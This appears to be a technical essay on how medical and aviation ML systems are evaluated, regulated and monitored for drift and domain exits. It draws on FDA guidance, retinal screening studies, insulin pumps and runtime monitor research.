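The draft is stricter about how manufacturers test a check if they include one. It gives the example of two hypothetical phone apps, A and B, that use the same model to detect a skin disease. App A rejects more photographs as low quality. Many of these may be sharp pictures of difficult cases, in which case A looks more accurate because it never attempts them.

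A hypothetical example illustrates how large the effect can be. Of 200 patients with the disease, 160 are easy cases, of which the model detects 95%, and 40 are hard cases, of which it detects 50%. B analyses everyone, while A rejects 30 of the hard cases.

| | App A | App B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 200 | 200 |
| Rejected as low quality | 30 | 0 |
| Detected | 157 | 172 |
| Detected, as a share of those analysed | 92% | 86% |
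| Detected, as a share of all 200 | 79% | 86% |

A manufacturer that reported accuracy only for the patients its app analysed would make the worse app look better. The FDA recommends reporting how many cases the check rejects and recalculating accuracy as if the model had got all of them wrong. The last row shows this recalculation for A. Performance figures can mislead in the same way for any system with a monitor that switches it off in difficult conditions, including one in a car or an aircraft.

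The draft's recommendations on uncertainty mostly concern information for reviewers and users about the device in general. They cover confidence intervals for accuracy figures, results for subgroups of patients, and studies of how much the output varies across repeated measurements. A doctor can learn from these that a program misses between 9% and 18% of cases, but not whether it is likely to be wrong about the patient in the room. Under EASA's objective EXP-04, by contrast, the system should indicate confidence in its output during operation.

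### IDx-DR: a device that refuses some patients

IDx-DR checks image quality and gives no diagnosis if the photographs are inadequate. The operator can then retake them, using eye drops to widen the patient's pupils if necessary. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* reports the study behind the device's authorisation. The researchers enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of retinopathy at primary care clinics. The operators first followed a standard training protocol. Certified photographers took separate, more detailed images, which a specialist reading centre graded to establish who had retinopathy.

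| Measure | Result | 95% confidence interval | Target set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: share of diseased patients detected | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% | Over 85% |
| Specificity: share of patients without the disease correctly cleared | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% | Over 82.5% |
| Imageability: share of patients whose images the program could analyse | 96.1% | 94.6–97.3% | – |

The first two figures apply only to patients who received a result, so the FDA's worst-case calculation is useful here too. About 23.8% of the participants had more than mild retinopathy, so in a group of 1,000 similar patients, 238 would have the disease. The program would reject 39 of the 1,000. If all 39 had the disease, the program would detect 87.2% of the remaining 199 cases, or about 174, which is 73% of the 238. If none of them did, it would detect 87.2% of the 238. The true value is probably much nearer the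 top of that range, but the trial's sensitivity alone does not establish that.

The worst case is also less bad for patients than it looks. Refusing to give a result is safer than missing disease, because a diseased patient with a negative result goes home reassured, while a clinic can send a rejected patient to an eye specialist. This holds only if the patient can get to see one.

According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the manufacturer of IDx-DR assumes liability for the program's diagnoses by contract, which is exceptional. A primary care clinician often can't judge a retinal photograph and so could hardly monitor the program. IDx-DR therefore has to detect inadequate images itself, but the clinic still has to check for pregnancy and earlier diagnoses that would put a patient outside the intended use.

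### Google's system in Thai clinics

The same kind of check affected patients in Thailand, where Emma Beede and other Google researchers observed the use of Google's retinal program at 11 clinics and interviewed the staff. They published the results in 2020. Before the program, nurses photographed patients' retinas and sent the images to a specialist, and patients could wait weeks for an answer. The program was supposed to give the answer during the visit.

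In the first six months, nurses put 1,838 images through the system, and it rejected 21% of them. Google's developers had set a high standard for image quality to avoid wrong answers. Most of the clinics had no room that staff could fully darken, so patients' pupils stayed small and the photographs came out dim or blurred. Slow internet connections also caused delays, because the images had to be uploaded for analysis.

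Under the study's original rules, a patient with an unreadable image had to see a specialist, often at another site. Someone with healthy eyes could have to travel far and miss work. Nurses spent extra time retaking photographs, and some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because they feared causing unnecessary hardship. One nurse said that the system rejected some blurry images that a person could still read.

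The 21% is not directly comparable with the 3.9% of patients whom IDx-DR could not analyse, because one counts images and the other counts patients after repeated attempts. If each Thai patient had one image per eye and refusals were independent, the share of patients with at least one refusal would be

$$1 - 0.79^2 \approx 38\%$$

In practice, a dark room affects both eyes, so the share would lie between 21% and 38%. Even 21% would be far too many for a screening programme that sends every refused patient to a specialist.

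The check arguably worked as intended, since the images were unlike the good photographs that the developers expected. The mistake was to assume that refusals would be rare and to respond to each one with a referral that required travel. The researchers later changed the procedure so that a specialist first reviewed the refused images with the patient's records, and referred the patient only if necessary. This spared people the journey without making the program accept worse images. A manufacturer could have found the problem before release by measuring the refusal rate in a few ordinary clinics, with their own lighting and staff.

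### Drift that no single patient reveals

After release, every patient can fit the label and every image can pass the quality check while the device's usefulness declines. Suppose that a program with the sensitivity and specificity of IDx-DR moves from a population in which 23.8% have the disease to one in which 10% do. The share of its positive results that are correct is

$$\frac{0.872\,p}{0.872\,p + 0.093\,(1-p)}$$

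where $p$ is the share of patients with the disease. This gives 75% in the first population and 51% in the second. Nothing has gone wrong with the program, but nearly half of the people it refers to a specialist now go for nothing. A doctor who sees one positive result has no way to tell.

The FDA draft lists such a change in prevalence among the things a manufacturer should watch, along with changes in patients' age or background, shifts in the input data, missing or duplicated records, and changes in how staff use the device. It also warns that users, including clinicians, may overlook a decline in performance because the device is part of a highly automated process with little human involvement, or because it predicts something that happens later, when a different professional is treating the patient.

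Its response is to lean on the manufacturer. How firmly depends on the route to market:

- **510(k)**, for a device that is substantially equivalent to one already on sale: the FDA generally does not require a monitoring plan, unless one is already a condition for that type of device.
- **De Novo**, for a new type of device with low or moderate risk: the FDA may make a plan compulsory for this device and later ones of the same type.
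- **Premarket approval**, for the highest-risk devices: a plan may be a condition of approval.

Manufacturers must by law report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, whatever the device's regulatory route. But retinal screening software that misses slightly more disease each month may cause no reportable event for years, because the patients it misses lose their sight slowly.

Missed disease is also hard to count. Specialists examine the patients whom the program refers, so the manufacturer can learn how many referrals were unnecessary, but nobody rechecks the eyes of patients with a negative result for perhaps a year. The manufacturer can instead watch the share of positive results, which needs no follow-up, but this is a weak signal. If a worn camera lowered the sensitivity from 87.2% to 70%, the share of positives among patients like those in the trial would fall only from 27.8%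 to 23.7%. At a clinic that tests 100 patients a month, the monthly figure often changes that much by chance. The fall would exceed twice its standard error only after about 480 patients, or nearly five months. By then the clinic would have missed about 20 more diseased patients than it would have with a good camera.

Pooling data from clinics speeds this up but can hide one bad camera, just as fleet averages can hide one flying school's figures. Paying specialists to re-examine a random sample of patients who tested negative would measure sensitivity directly, but would be expensive.

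The comparison also needs a fixed standard for who counts as diseased. *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* cites a Dutch study in which the sensitivity of IDx-DR (now called LumineticsCore) ranged from 79% to 91% depending on the grading standard. A manufacturer that changed the standard between two years could mistake the effect of that change for drift, or miss real drift that the change hid.

### What a change control plan permits

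When a manufacturer finds drift, the obvious remedy is often to retrain the model, but a significant change to an authorised device normally needs a new application to the FDA. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer seek approval for changes in advance. In its original application, the manufacturer describes which changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and what effects they could have. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The agency published its current final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that plans are available on all three routes to market and that some modifications still require a new application.

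Suppose an update to a retinal camera makes its photographs darker, and the share of refused patients rises from 4% to 9%. The program's plan allows retraining on new images from the same camera, as long as the new version reaches 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity on images it has never seen. The manufacturer can then release the new version with updated labelling, but can't release it under the plan if it reaches only 83% sensitivity. If monitoring shows that clinics are using the program on pregnant patients, the plan doesn't allow retraining it for them, because that would extend the intended use. The manufacturer has to either persuade the clinics to stop or apply for the wider use with new evidence.

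Such a plan helps only after someone has found the drift. It also doesn't protect patients who come in while the manufacturer collects images, retrains and tests, which can easily take months. During that time the manufacturer needs another measure, such as warning the clinics, undoing the camera update or suspending the program where refusals are most frequent.

### The 2025 request for comment and the 2026 discussion paper

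In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the FDA acknowledged that it was still looking for good monitoring methods. It wrote that many AI-enabled devices are evaluated mainly with retrospective tests or fixed benchmarks, which cannot predict how the devices will behave when conditions change. It asked which measurements and data sources people use in practice, how they combine expert review with automatic monitoring, what triggers a closer investigation, and how they define and respond to a decline in performance. A binding rule on drift would have to settle these questions. The agency was particularly interested in methods already working at scale in clinics. Comments closed on 1 December 2025.

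The agency's closest follow-up was a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, released on 18 August 2026. It deals with devices that generate text or other open-ended output, and it is neither draft nor final guidance. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) links it to advisory committee meetings in November 2024 and November 2025, so it is not simply the outcome of the request. According to the law firm, formal policy could take months or years.

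The FDA's discussion paper would rely more on the device itself to detect when it leaves its intended scope. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists ten proposed areas of testing. One is whether the device stays within its scope, including when a long conversation gradually drifts out of it or a user tries to manipulate the device. Refusing too many legitimate requests also counts as a failure, so the test covers both missed exits and false alarms. Two other areas are whether the device recognises uncertainty and defers to a clinician, and whether it escalates emergencies. Functions for patients may count as riskier than functions for professionals, because patients can't check the output.

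The most disputed proposal is to accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The manufacturer might repeat the original benchmarks periodically, have independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watch for drift. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies bring such devices to market, strongly supports the trade. It argues that a study before release covers one version and one population, while monitoring catches failures that nobody could have predicted. This is true, but those failures will already have reached patients, and the retinal example suggests that a moderate decline can stay hidden for a long time. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that the FDA has suggested similar trades before but has been reluctant to make them. Lenz also thinks that the controls after release may require new legal powers.

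Many generative devices depend on another company's general model, so they can also change when that company updates it. Their answers could then differ even if the patients, cameras and questions stayed the same. Covington reports that the FDA asks how manufacturers could detect and respond to such updates, for example through contracts or technical controls. Innolitics suggests rerunning a fixed performance test every night, which would catch a large change within a day, but only on the kinds of questions in the test.

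### European rules

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, the manufacturer's label, instructions, promotional material and clinical evaluation define a device's intended purpose. The regulation makes the order of risk controls in ISO 14971 legally binding and says that protective measures include alarms "if necessary". It therefore doesn't require every device to detect domain exits, but it gives an authority a firm basis for asking why a particular device relies on a warning.

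The duties after release are broader than in the United States. Every manufacturer needs a system, proportionate to the risk, for monitoring its devices on the market. It must report a statistically significant increase in certain less serious incidents, even if no single one would be reportable. Its clinical follow-up should also look for systematic misuse and off-label use. This could reveal, for example, that a fifth of a retinal program's patients had an earlier diagnosis, an exit that neither the program nor the individual clinics had detected.

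The AI Act will add requirements for AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale. Providers will have to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions, make it as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in its surroundings, and collect performance data throughout its lifetime. The Act's human oversight rules, which EASA is adapting for aviation, also require that people can stop the system. Hospitals and other organisations that use the system must monitor its operation according to the instructions and, as far as they control the input data, make sure that the data suit the intended purpose. A clinic that takes photographs in a badly lit room would therefore share responsibility for those photographs.

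| Who must notice | United States | EU Medical Device Regulation | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | Labelling tells it which patients and inputs are suitable | Instructions do the same | Must monitor operation and check the inputs it controls |
| Manufacturer | Must report serious events; monitoring plan depends on the route to market | Must monitor every device and report trends | Must collect performance data throughout the lifetime |
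| Device | Whatever checks its risk analysis makes necessary | The same, with alarms where necessary | Must record events and resist errors as far as possible |

These AI Act requirements do not yet apply to medical devices. They were due to apply from 2 August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus, a set of changes that the European Parliament and the Council agreed on in 2026, moves the date to 2 August 2028. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed applying the Act to medical devices only through the device rules, much as it already works for aircraft. For now, the Medical Device Regulation is the main source of European duties.

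### Closed-loop devices

An automated insulin delivery system has a glucose sensor under the skin, a pump, and a program that adjusts the dose every few minutes. It mostly runs without a clinician, often while the user is asleep. The manufacturer can hardly rely on someone noticing a bad reading in time, so it manages that risk by building the checks and the response into the device. The FDA has separate guidance for these closed-loop devices, and the EU regulation requires devices that deliver substances to prevent or indicate any dangerous error in the amount.

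Medtronic's MiniMed 670G insulin pump, which the FDA approved in 2016, left automatic mode if sensor data were missing or doubtful. It also responded if its program had been giving the maximum permitted dose for four hours or the minimum for two and a half. A program that stays at either limit for that long is evidently failing to control the glucose level, and the pump can detect this without identifying the cause, which could be a faulty sensor, a blocked tube or an illness. In many of these cases, the pump first switched to a fixed, cautious rate for up to 90 minutes and prompted the user to act. It then returned to the rate that the user and doctor had programmed for use without automation.

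A limit on the dose also gives the checks time to work. Suppose a user's glucose is at a healthy 100 mg/dL, but the sensor reads 200. One unit of insulin lowers this user's glucose by 50 mg/dL, and the pump may give at most one unit an hour more than the user needs. Glucose below 70 mg/dL is too low, so the surplus becomes dangerous at

$$\frac{100 - 70}{50} = 0.6\ \text{units}$$

which the pump reaches after 36 minutes. With a reading every five minutes, the device has about seven readings in which to discover the error. If the limit were half as high, it would have 72 minutes. If there were no limit, the program could give two units at once to correct the false reading, and no later alarm could take the insulin back. (Real insulin acts over several hours and real programs account for it, so the actual times differ.)

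Even these devices rely on their users to catch some exits. Paracetamol made the 670G's sensor read too high, and the pump could not detect when a user had taken it. The instructions warned against taking it, the same approach used for pregnancy with the retinal program, but here a missed exit could cause harm the same night. Manufacturers of some later sensors reduced the interference enough that ordinary doses no longer matter and don't need to be detected.

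## How a running system detects that it has left its domain

Checking the insulin pump's four-hour rule requires only a clock and a record of recent doses. Detection is harder for a camera-based system because no single reading shows whether an image resembles the ones it was tested on. Most runtime monitors are one of four types, and many systems combine several.

| Family | Input | Computation | Output | Typical failure |
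|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range and rule checks | Measured conditions, such as altitude | Compare values with written limits | The limit that the system has broken | Misses a condition that has no sensor or no limit |
| Temporal rules | A stream of readings with their times | Look for a forbidden pattern over a period | The broken rule and the time | Reacts late, or misses a pattern outside the rule |
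| Distance from the training data | The model's input, reduced to a few numbers | Measure how far those numbers lie from the training data | A distance, with an alarm above a threshold | Misses a change that does not affect those numbers |
| Confidence and disagreement | The output of one model or several | Calculate a confidence or a spread | A score, with an alarm beyond a threshold | Models can be confident and wrong, or share a mistake |

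Range checks and temporal rules give a yes-or-no answer. The other two families produce a score, so designers have to choose a threshold, and every choice trades missed exits against false alarms. *Monitizer* (2024), which presents a tool for building and comparing monitors, describes detecting unfamiliar inputs as a search for a good heuristic.

### Range and rule checks

A range check compares a sensor reading with the limits in the ODD and, if the reading is outside them, raises an alarm that identifies the broken limit. Engineers can inspect such a check line by line, which makes it the easiest kind of monitor to certify.

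In DLR's drone trial, Torens and colleagues flew a drone 12 times over an airfield with mannequins standing in for people. Six of the flights deliberately broke at least one limit of the person detector's ODD, for example by flying at 80 m when the limit was 50 m, or by tilting the camera 45°. The researchers marked the mannequins by hand in 587 images, chosen at random from 6,993, and compared the marks with the detector's output.

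| | All images | Images inside the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| Precision: share of detections that were correct | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| Recall: share of mannequins detected | 0.51 | 0.87 |

The detector missed 49% of the mannequins overall but only 13% of those in images taken inside the ODD. This difference supports the limits the team had chosen based on its training data and engineering judgement.

But the size of the improvement depends on the flight plan. If nine flights had broken the limits instead of six, the results for all images would probably have been worse, and the monitor would have looked better. Rejecting an image also removes its mannequins from the calculation, as with the skin app that looked accurate because it rejected hard cases. The team calculated the improvement after the flights and did not connect the monitor to the autopilot, so the trial shows that the limits separate good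 images from bad ones, but not that the monitor makes a landing safer.

A rule can also calculate a limit from current conditions. *SOTIF risk mitigation based on unified ODD monitoring for autonomous vehicles* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a monitor that sets a driverless car's speed limit based on rainfall. The monitor uses the rain rate to estimate how far the car's lidar (a laser scanner) can detect an object and how much grip the road offers, then calculates the highest speed at which the car could stop within the detection distance. Regulation 157 links speed to sensor range in a similar way.

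In their experiment, light rain of 2.5 mm an hour cut the detection distance from 174 to 90 m, which lowered the speed limit from 60 to 41 km/h. In heavier rain the distance increased again, to 105 m at 8 mm an hour and 120 m at 16 mm, which raised the speed limit to 43 and then 47 km/h. A car following these limits would therefore speed up as the rain got heavier. The researchers measured reflections from only three objects at fixed distances, so a measurement problem seems more likely than a real benefit of heavy rain. A range check would enforce these limits even if they were wrong.

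The same framework also monitors a traffic rule and road damage. Chinese law requires drivers who meet an oncoming vehicle on a road without a centre line or barrier to slow down and keep right. The monitor checks whether all the rule's conditions hold and, if so, passes the required behaviour to the driving software. To detect road damage, it fits a flat surface to the lidar points and looks for clusters of points more than 2 cm from it. Yu and colleagues demonstrate each function in a single scenario, mostly in simulation, so their results give no rate of missed exits or false alarms.

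### Rules over a stream of signals

Some exits show up only in a sequence of readings. To detect them, a monitor stores recent readings or a running summary, such as a timer, and raises an alarm if the sequence breaks a rule.

DLR's drone had to follow a series of waypoints inside a virtual tube around its planned route. The monitor started a timer at each waypoint and reset it when the drone came within a set distance of the next. On one flight, the drone stayed inside the tube for the whole planned route but took too long to reach waypoint 4, so the timer expired. A position check alone would have missed this delay. The timer also kept running after the last waypoint because the drone turned for home without getting close enough to reset it. That alarm may have been caused more by an overly strict tolerance than by a problem with the flight.

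Temporal rules can also filter out brief disturbances. Suppose a landing aid takes six images a second and raises an alarm only after 12 consecutive images with low contrast. A single bad image doesn't trigger the alarm, but a real exit goes unreported for about two seconds, in which an aircraft at 100 knots covers roughly 100 m. Patchy fog that spoils 11 of every 12 images would never trigger the alarm. Raising the alarm when any 9 of the last 12 images are bad would catch the patchy fog but would cause more false alarms.

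How much this filtering helps depends on whether errors are isolated or come in runs. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), the public edition of Daedalean's second report with EASA, describes both patterns. A network may go wrong on one image and recover on the next, because changing a single pixel is sometimes enough to correct the output. In conditions with little training data, errors tend to come in runs. Averaging over several images removes isolated errors, but a run of similar errors survives and can look like a steady, believable measurement. Averaging is therefore least useful after an exit, when the system needs it most, because an exit often takes the system into conditions with little training data.

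### Distance from the training data

Nobody can write limits for an image pixel by pixel. A colour image of 512 × 512 pixels contains 786,432 numbers, and almost every possible combination of them looks like static. A monitor in this family therefore works with a summary:

1. During development, engineers reduce each training image to a few numbers, such as brightness and contrast.
2. They calculate the mean of these numbers and how they vary together.
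3. In operation, the monitor reduces each new image to the same numbers.
4. It calculates how far they lie from the mean and raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold.

A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance. For an input $x$, training mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together, its square is

$$D^2(x) = (x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)$$

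Take the brightness of the image and the height of the sun, and standardise both, so that 0 is the average and 2 means two standard deviations above it. Images are usually brighter when the sun is higher, so let the correlation $\rho$ be 0.9. For two standardised values, the formula becomes

$$D^2 = \frac{x_1^2 - 2\rho\,x_1x_2 + x_2^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

A very bright image with a very high sun is the point (2, 2), and a very bright image with a very low sun is (2, −2):

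$$D^2(2,2) = \frac{4 - 7.2 + 4}{0.19} \approx 4.2 \qquad D^2(2,-2) = \frac{4 + 7.2 + 4}{0.19} = 80$$

If the training data follow a normal distribution, 99% of them have a squared distance below 9.2. The point (2, 2) is well within this threshold, while (2, −2) is far outside it and might mean that the camera is pointing straight into the evening sun. A range check that allows values between −3 and 3 would accept both points. If the two values were uncorrelated, both points would have a squared distance of 8 and pass the distance check too.

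The calculation assumes that the training data form a single cluster around their mean. If half of the images come from bright days and half from dark evenings, the mean lies between the two groups. An image of medium brightness then has a distance of zero even though the network never trained on anything like it. Designers can describe each group separately, but only if they know the groups exist.

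DLR's image monitor is of this kind. It measures brightness, saturation, edges and entropy (how varied the pixel values are). According to Torens and colleagues, a stricter threshold should make the detector more accurate on the images the monitor accepts, but it leaves the drone without a working detector more often.

They tested the idea by sticking three layers of transparent tape over the lens for the last flight. Altitude, speed and camera angle all stayed within the ODD, so the range checks on flight conditions could not detect the fault. Brightness, saturation and entropy barely changed either, so a monitor that measured only those three properties would probably have missed the tape. But the edge measure never exceeded 0.01 in the blurred images and never fell below 0.1 in the comparison images, so any threshold between those values would have separated the two sets perfectly. The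 test covered only one artificial fault on one flight.

Cima and colleagues explain that if the summaries of new images differ from those of the training images, the images must come from a different distribution. Matching summaries do not show that the distributions are the same, because very different images can have the same summary, as when a river and a runway are equally bright.

Summary measures of the whole image are especially weak when the task is to detect other aircraft, because a helicopter can occupy one pixel of a 12-megapixel image. If sunlight saturates 5% of an otherwise evenly lit image, raising the brightness there from 0.5 to the maximum of 1, the average brightness rises only to 0.525, although the camera can no longer detect anything in that part of the sky. Cima and colleagues therefore suggest calculating brightness and contrast for separate regions. They would combine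 these measures with checks on altitude, speed, time and location, and add a learned detector for changes that the simpler measures miss. They describe this as a design and give no measured detection rates. They also want developers to estimate how often the system would fail to detect unfamiliar data.

One such learned detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then reconstructs it from them. After training on familiar images, it should reconstruct unfamiliar ones badly, and the size of the error is the alarm signal. Cima and colleagues cite an experimental system that steers a taxiing aircraft along the runway centreline and includes an autoencoder among its monitors. To enforce safety, its designers trusted satellite and inertial navigation and a conventional vision program that detected the same line, but not the autoencoder.

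### The model's own confidence and disagreement between models

A network that sorts objects into categories usually ends with a calculation called softmax, which turns a raw score $v_i$ for each category into a share:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{v_i}}{\sum_j e^{v_j}}$$

If an aircraft detector gives scores of 1 for background, 5 for a helicopter and 2 for an aeroplane, the helicopter's share after softmax is about 94%. The monitor withholds the output if the highest share is below a threshold, for example 80%. This check takes almost no extra computing.

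The shares always add up to 100%, whatever the camera is pointed at, so an unfamiliar object can still get a high score. In a demonstration at Daedalean, an aircraft detector identified a traffic cone as a helicopter. A plausible cause is that its training images included a helicopter whose rotor sits on a roughly cone-shaped part. A low-confidence alarm helps only if the unfamiliar object happens to produce low or evenly matched scores.

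A share of 94% is also a probability only if the network is calibrated, meaning that about 94% of the outputs with that confidence are correct. Cima and colleagues note that researchers found neural networks well calibrated in 2005 but no longer so in 2017, after networks had grown and training methods had changed. Developers can correct the figures by rescaling them on images held back from training, but those images normally come from inside the domain, so the correction offers no assurance outside it. Cima and colleagues likewise note that any uncertainty estimate a network learns to produce makes sense only for data like those in training. This seriously limits confidence monitoring under EASA's objective EXP-07.

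A system can compare the answers of several models instead of relying on one model's confidence. Designers train, say, three networks with different starting values or structures, and the system runs all three on every image and measures how far their answers differ. In clear weather the networks might place the aircraft 2.0, 2.1 and 2.3 m from the centreline. In fog they might give 2.1, 7.5 and −3.0 m, and the spread of 10.5 m would trigger an alarm. The answers can differ this much on unfamiliar images because training pushes the networks towards similar answers only on images like those they were trained on.

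Comparing the outputs of several networks typically fails when they all make the same mistake. Three networks trained on the same photographs may all mistake the same river for a runway and agree on its position to within a metre. Running three networks also takes about three times as much computing as running one, which matters on a small aircraft. Another method needs only one trained network. The monitor makes slightly altered copies of the image and checks whether the network's output changes much.

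### Three monitors on one runway detector

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* compares different kinds of monitor on the same network and images. The network finds the runway in an image taken during landing. The researchers trained it on synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 others. They counted an image as an error if the network missed the runway or drew a box that did not match it closely enough.

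They tried three monitors, alone and together. A range check compares the aircraft's position and angles with the permitted approach path. An image check measures the same four properties as DLR's monitor and rejects an image if any of them is extreme compared with the training images. The third monitor checks the values in the network's last layer. Before the test, the researchers recorded these values for correct detections, grouped them, and drew the smallest possible box around each group. A detection whose values fall outside every box triggers an alarm.

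The results below are per 1,000 images. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the share of errors among the images that the monitor let through.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct outputs rejected | Error rate after monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Range check | 46 | 156 | 159 | 19.6% |
| Image check | 41 | 161 | 150 | 19.9% |
| Internal boxes | 40 | 162 | 66 | 18.1% |
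| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 | 17.7% |

Together the monitors caught 97 errors, nearly half of the total, and they mostly caught different ones. But they rejected 408 images, and this lowered the error rate among the rest only from 20.2% to 17.7%. Rejecting 408 images at random would have caught about 82 errors. The range check caught 46 errors, barely more than the 41 expected by chance, while the internal boxes caught 40, almost twice the 21 expected by chance.

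The range check did far worse here than on DLR's drone. One likely reason is that DLR exceeded its limits by wide margins, while a runway image from just outside the approach path may look much like one from just inside. The range check also covered only position and angles, because the data set had no information on weather or lighting.

The image check rejected 19% of these ordinary test images, although its threshold was meant to exclude only the extremes. The 22 runways in the training data were probably too few to show how much runways vary. If so, many of the alarms result from a gap in the training data, and collecting more data would be a better remedy than adjusting the threshold.

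The researchers then degraded the images with brightness changes, two kinds of blur, fog and noise. Under the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 816 of every 1,000 images. The image check rejected every image, while the internal boxes caught only 47 of the errors. The noise had evidently disturbed the network's internal values without pushing them out of the boxes. Under medium frosted-glass blur, however, the image check caught only 60 of 386 errors. The researchers conclude that the monitors reject too many usable images to be used in safety-critical systems.

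### Unfamiliar inputs or wrong outputs

In the heaviest simulated fog, the network was wrong on 293 images per 1,000 and right on 707. The image check rejected 281 of the wrong outputs, but also 666 of the correct ones. It therefore detected almost all the images that were unlike the training images, but was poor at distinguishing wrong outputs from correct ones.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that monitors should detect a model's errors. It defines the model's scope as the set of inputs for which its output is correct, and argues that monitors should reject inputs outside it. According to the paper, researchers began detecting unfamiliar inputs as a proxy for detecting errors, then came to treat it as the goal.

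Part of the argument is that "unfamiliar" has no clear boundary. The researchers brightened a standard set of small photographs in steps, and one network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. Whoever builds the test has to decide at which step the photographs became unfamiliar, and a monitor's score depends on that decision. It is usually much clearer whether an output is correct.

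The other part is that networks often get familiar inputs wrong and unfamiliar inputs right. Guérin and colleagues measured how often this happens in 54 test scenarios built from 27 data sets and two types of network. The unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, had artificial changes such as blur, or contained small alterations designed to fool the network. Because the researchers knew which images were unfamiliar, they could simulate a detector that classified every image correctly as familiar or unfamiliar. Even with new kinds of object, the easiest case, this detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most scenarios. It did worse with the two kinds of altered image, where it also rejected many correct outputs.

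The 7% figure probably understates the problem for a system in service, because a larger share of errors happens inside the domain when exits are rarer. Suppose a network is wrong on 6% of familiar images and on every unfamiliar one. In a test with 1,000 images of each kind, a perfect detector of unfamiliar images catches 1,000 of the 1,060 errors, or 94%. If only 10 unfamiliar images arrive for every 1,000 familiar ones, it catches 10 of 70 errors, or 14%.

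The choice of target also affects how developers build a monitor. One of the networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. A detector of unfamiliar inputs should accept these images, but a detector of errors should not use them as examples of normal operation. When Guérin and colleagues left such images out while building one type of monitor, it caught 77% of errors on average instead of 75%. The share of its alarms that were justified stayed at about 68%, with a slight but statistically significant fall. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose thresholds for monitors, also targets errors for these reasons.

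*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, September 2026) supports them. The study tested monitors on one program that plans a car's path and another that maps the lanes around the car. A planning failure was a path that averaged more than 2 m from a human driver's, or a collision that the human had avoided. The scores below give the probability that a monitor ranks a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

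| What the monitor uses | Path planner | Lane mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliarity of the program's internal image data | 0.500–0.526 | 0.636–0.729 |
| Internal data, after training on known failures | 0.844 | 0.780 |
| Outputs only, after training on known failures | 0.900 | 0.825 |
| Outputs and internal data, after training on known failures | 0.890 | 0.811 |

For the planner, the monitor that received the outputs also received the car's motion and the driving command (left, right or straight on). Using it to reject the riskiest 20% of situations cut the failure rate from 31% to 17%. Measuring unfamiliarity did not help with the planner but helped moderately with the map. Access to the programs' internal data added no measurable benefit, which is encouraging for anyone who has to monitor software bought from another company.

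Some of the monitors' success comes from distinguishing turns from straight roads. When Advani and colleagues defined failure as a wrong final heading, the driving command alone scored 0.795, because such failures are common in turns and rare on straight roads. Within sharp turns, every monitor was close to chance. The results show that unfamiliarity is a poor guide to errors in ordinary driving. Because the test drives came from the same data collection as the training drives, the study did not test how well any of these monitors detects a departure from the domain.

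The reply to Guérin and colleagues is that the test evidence behind an approval covers only the domain. The network was right on 71% of images in heavy fog, but until the developers ran that test, they had no basis for trusting any particular output in fog, even a correct one. Similarly, a pilot who follows correct guidance outside the domain has no test evidence that it is correct.

This reply has at least partly persuaded some of the critics. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, which shares three authors with the 2022 paper, accepts that a network may work outside its ODD but holds that it should not receive data from outside it. The paper keeps error detection as a separate task for images that have passed the other checks.

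An error detector is also untested outside the domain, because developers build it from the model's behaviour on the data they have. The internal boxes, for example, were the best single monitor on ordinary images but caught 6% of the errors under the strongest noise.

The reply is the stronger argument on the narrower question of whether a system has left its domain, because an approval needs an exit detector even if many of the outputs it blocks would have been correct. But Guérin and colleagues are right that a high score for detecting unfamiliar inputs is a poor guide to how many errors will get through, and a safety case that presents one as evidence of the other is misleading. Developers should measure exit detection against the domain boundary and error detection against the correct answers. The harm from blocking correct outputs depends on what takes over. For example, losing a landing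 aid in fog is a minor problem if the pilot can climb away, but a serious one if fuel is short.

### What no detector can learn from familiar data alone

Developers may want a detector that learns from familiar data and then recognises anything unfamiliar. Mathematicians have asked when this is possible. They call detection "learnable" if some method, trained on enough familiar examples and no unfamiliar ones, can get as close as desired to the best possible error rate in every situation under consideration.

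One obstacle to detection is that the same input can come from inside or outside the domain. For example, a retinal photograph of a pregnant patient can look exactly like one of a patient who is not pregnant. A rule that uses only the input cannot always be right when the two sides overlap in this way. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove that detection is not learnable when the situations considered include every such overlap.

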